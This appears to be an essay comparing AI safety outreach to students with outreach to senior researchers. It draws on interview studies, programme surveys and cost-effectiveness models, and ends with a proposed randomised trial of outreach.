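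Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 answered. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work.

Because 95% of people replied, silence from the unpersuaded can't explain these figures. But there was no comparison group, and respondents weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. Of the 47 who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. Some of those 35 may have come away with better reasons for doubt, and others may have said yes out of politeness. The figure for new actions is harder to inflate, but oddly, none of the 13 people who had said they might be interested in alignment research later reported doing anything new.

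Age and rank predicted little. People who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. Senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment (correlation 0.27), and researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (0.37). Even these correlations may be noise. One version of the analysis tested at least 366 pairings of a personal characteristic with an answer, and 17 were statistically significant, when about 18 would be expected by chance.

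The interviews don't show that career stage is irrelevant, either. With 82 replies, the shares of junior and senior researchers reporting a lasting effect could have differed by up to about 22 percentage points without reaching statistical significance.

Earlier exposure to AI safety looks like a more useful predictor of interest. Among people who answered a question about working on alignment, 37% of those who had already heard of AI safety were interested or already working on it, compared with 10% of those who had not. But the second figure comes from only about ten people, and Gates tended not to ask interviewees who had dismissed the arguments. People new to the subject may have been slightly more likely to report a lasting effect. The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether someone said during the interview that they had changed their mind (correlation 0.49).

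Gates still thinks career stage should affect how one talks to people. Established researchers have a worked-out picture of their field, and fitting a new idea into it takes more dialogue than it does with younger people. Gates worried that young effective altruists sometimes treat researchers as "young, influenceable proto-EAs".

### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, formed a different impression of senior academics while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations at talks, poster sessions and group meetings. He was reporting his own experience and kept no systematic record of who said what. Most of the people he spoke to were doctoral students.

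He found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive, although they were far from doing research and sometimes lacked the background to discuss details. Doctoral students were mostly interested but had already committed to a topic. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, although he had met only a handful of professors and a few seemed intrigued.

Hobbhahn suggests that professors have status tied to their current subject and have watched many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He also points out that he had much less experience than they did. If that gap was the main reason for their reaction, a professor who dismissed a doctoral student might have listened to another professor, and Hobbhahn's impression would reflect his own junior position as much as the professors' attitudes.

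Few of the academics who agreed with Hobbhahn did anything about it. He eventually stopped trying to convert people and adopted the rule "explain don't convince". Academics listened more readily when he started with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding how a neural network reaches its answers, than when he started with human extinction. They took papers more seriously than blog posts. Like many of Gates's interviewees, they also wanted to know which problems they could work on with their existing skills. Outreach to established researchers therefore needs people who know each specialty, which makes it more expensive.

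Convincing academics of AI risk can matter even if they never work on AI safety. Hobbhahn notes that they still review the field's papers, influence its funding and teach the next generation, so it makes a difference whether they think the subject is respectable.

### What student programmes report

Programmes for students and recent graduates have grown quickly. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to a nonprofit called Kairos. Kairos has since raised $50 million for two years of work (Kairos, 2026) and now supports more than 100 group organisers a semester, up from 15. Its research programme SPAR, which pairs learners with mentors, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people.

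Kairos staff found that about 80 people from their programmes had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of their university group found roles in AI safety that year, which they call an outlier.

Figures on how many people enter AI safety after a talent programme don't show how many would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found that none had published a comparison group and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Every programme scores its applicants, rejects most of them and has their contact details, so each could form a comparison group from the applicants it rejected.

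Thomas-Walters points out that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. To use invented proportions, if half of the 80 people would have entered the field without Kairos, and equally good candidates would have filled half of the other 40 jobs, the gain would be 20 people.

The research fellowship MATS, which takes about 120 fellows in each cohort, publishes more about its outcomes than most. In its 2024 alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen would have entered the field anyway. MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from engaged and successful alumni, so it warns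 against treating the results as a controlled estimate.

AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates the share of participants who became safety researchers because of the camp. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the people who did not answer the survey. If none of them became safety researchers because of the camp, the share is 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The assessor thought 5% to 10% more likely.

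### Programmes for experienced researchers

Far fewer organisers have approached people in mid-career. Arkose, a nonprofit, held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It found 179 of them by emailing people who had published at leading conferences. Of those who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so the share would fall to 41% if the call had no such effect on the others. Arkose's survey is also a weaker test than Gates's, because Gates waited five months before asking.

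Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. Several funders had told Arkose that it fell just short of their standard. They gave little explanation, and its staff could only guess that funders feared a clumsy approach would put senior people off AI risk for good.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes a single workshop, which may never run again, as the closest thing to an entry route for mid-career people. Kairos now plans workshops for the same group. The lack of successful programmes for established researchers is therefore poor evidence that they can't be persuaded. The people now entering AI safety may be young mostly because the programmes set out to reach young people.

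### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, has tried to compare programmes in a common unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses a quality-adjusted research year. This equals one year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The Center's analysts counted a professor as ten research scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one, and they valued research 20% less for each year of delay.

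They also applied the method to events for professionals at a leading machine learning conference.

| Programme | Main audience | Cost | Adjusted research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | School pupils | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | Undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | Undergraduates and doctoral students | $350,000 | 140 |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |
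| Prize competition | Professionals | $65,000 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | Professionals | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | Professionals | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year | None | $500,000 | 170 |

The social event scores so well because it cost only about $15 per person and because many guests were professors, who carry the largest weight. The analysts also assumed that it would shift each guest's research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards, but nobody measured this. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, the event would score about 290, below the undergraduate stipends. The analysts describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses.

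The models are more useful for showing the effect of delay. The student group was worth 980 adjusted research years before the analysts accounted for delay, lower productivity early and late in a career, and people leaving AI research, and 50 afterward. These adjustments cut the value of the professional events by a factor of about 14, the student group by about 20, and the undergraduate stipends by about 50.

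### A worked comparison

An invented example with fewer assumptions shows which of them matter most. Suppose the same budget can reach 100 students or 20 professors. Of the students, 10% change their views and 40% of those stay in research, which gives

100 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 people

after five years of training. Of the professors, 10% also change their views, 90% of those stay, and each brings in one student, which gives

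20 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 2 = 3.6 people

Half of these are professors who can begin at once. If 5% of the professors change their views, the result is 1.8 people, and if 20% do, it is 7.2.

Counting people ignores how long they work and when. Suppose every student, including those recruited by professors, trains for five years and then works for 35, and every professor works for another 15 years, starting now. The table then gives total research years, with and without the 20% yearly discount that the Center for AI Safety used. In the last row, students train for only one year.

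| What counts | 100 students | 20 professors, 5% change | 20 professors, 10% change | 20 professors, 20% change | Share of professors who must change to match the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People after five years | 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11% |
| Research years, no discount | 140 | 45 | 90 | 180 | 16% |
| Research years, 20% discount | 6.6 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 23.3 | 6% |
| 20% discount, one year of training | 16.0 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 31.8 | 10% |

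If research in 2050 is worth as much as research now, outreach to professors is justified only if they are considerably more open than students to ideas about AI risk. If research loses a fifth of its value each year, outreach to professors is justified even if they are little more than half as open as students. Halving the time students spend in training would affect the comparison about as much as a large difference in openness.

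The result also depends on how many people each persuaded professor brings in. To match the four people gained through outreach to students, 22% of professors must change their minds if they bring in nobody else, but under 6% is enough if each brings in three students. Nobody has measured how many students a persuaded professor brings in, and Gates's interviews and Hobbhahn's conversations can't be used to distinguish a 5% persuasion rate from a 20% one.

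### When AI does more of the research

An undergraduate who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032. The people MATS Research interviewed expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They said experienced engineers already got far more out of AI tools than beginners, because experienced engineers noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. They also expected judgement about which research to pursue to become more valuable.

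If they are right, students will arrive late and with skills that are losing value. In an extreme version of the worked comparison, AI systems take over alignment research entirely after five years. The 100 students contribute nothing, while the 1.8 persuaded professors contribute nine research years in total. A discount of 20% a year would be far too low for someone who expects this.

Kairos has drawn the opposite conclusion about students. It used to estimate that its best participants needed one to three years to start making a difference, and considered moving away from early-career work for that reason. It now estimates five to nine months. If most students were that quick, the last row of the table would apply, and students and professors would rank about equally.

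But the new estimate covers only the most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30% in the programme for group organisers. Part of the speed also comes from people taking large risks, such as dropping out of university. Kairos also has an interest in the answer, since its funding depends on the value of early-career work. A better argument for targeting students is that some of the useful work isn't research. Kairos thinks the field now needs people who can run projects and organisations more than it needs researchers, and such work may not require a doctorate.

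Rapid progress also changes how hard people are to persuade. Many of SPAR's new applicants said that recent events, including the arrival of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, had prompted their interest. If people are now persuaded by the news, outreach may add less than it did in 2022, since many of those it reaches would have become interested anyway. Progress could also make outreach to professors easier, because people in Gates's interviews who thought AI would never match human abilities seldom accepted the arguments about danger. Hobbhahn likewise thought academics took safety seriously mainly if they expected AI to transform the world soon. Both accounts predate ChatGPT, so they may be out of date.

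### The objection that outreach is recruitment

Outreach to either group presumes that the concern is right. If fears about advanced AI turn out to be badly exaggerated, a successful programme will have moved talented people away from better uses of their time. The enthusiasm of the people who join doesn't show that the concern is right, because both young and eminent scientists have embraced ideas that failed.

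The worry is greater with students. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, who compared academics' suspicion of the AI safety community to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article describes a close circle in which the same few donors fund the training programmes, the research organisations and, as it discloses, Transformer itself. A nineteen-year-old who joins a reading group knows less machine learning than a professor and is less able to spot a bad argument, and organisers who judge their success by placements have little reason to dwell on the objections. They may also be able to offer her money, friends and a career. If she leaves university and the concern proves mistaken, she bears most of the harm.

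There are reasonable replies to this objection. Students are adults, and AI companies and every other research field compete for them too. A student who never hears the warning also has her choice made for her, by default. These replies justify telling students about the arguments but not steering them to a conclusion. A course designed to address the objection would teach the best counterarguments, give time to sceptical researchers, discourage irreversible decisions and be judged by how well students could explain both sides.

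Directing outreach at professors instead does not remove the pressure on students. A student can stop attending a club more easily than she can refuse a topic her supervisor has just embraced, so the students the professor recruits in the worked comparison may be less free than those the organiser approached directly.

One advantage of outreach to established researchers is that they can correct the organisers' concerns about AI risk as well as spread them. Hobbhahn says that academics pointed him to research on interpretability and robustness that he had not known about, and that their criticism exposed missing steps in his reasoning. Transformer reports complaints that newcomers to AI safety reinvent methods that language researchers already had.

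### A trial that would settle the choice

As an easy first step, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed. Application scores already exist, and anyone can see online who now works in AI safety. Since each cohort is small, several programmes would have to pool their records. In the comments on her article, others suggested a lottery among the strongest applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows, and that every cohort matters when there may be only a few years left.

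Either study would show whether a fellowship speeds up careers, but not whether to approach students or professors, because everyone in it has already applied. Answering the second question would take a randomised trial of outreach itself. Organisers could take 90 computer science departments and assign 30 at random to outreach aimed at students, 30 to outreach aimed at faculty and 30 to none, spending the same amount on each of the first two groups. They would assign whole departments because professors and students influence each other.

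Six months later, researchers would ask everyone approached, and similar people in departments that received no outreach, what they believed and why. After two and five years, they would use public records to count everyone in each department who had moved into safety research, supervised it or advised a government on it. The count would include any students the professors had brought in and any professors the students had persuaded.

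With 20 students and five professors in each department, the trial would probably be large enough to detect effects of the size in the worked comparison, assuming that 1% of people would have moved into safety research anyway and that responses within a department are only slightly correlated. Distinguishing a gain of 4 people from a gain of 3.6 would take a much larger trial, but a difference that small would hardly matter to the choice.
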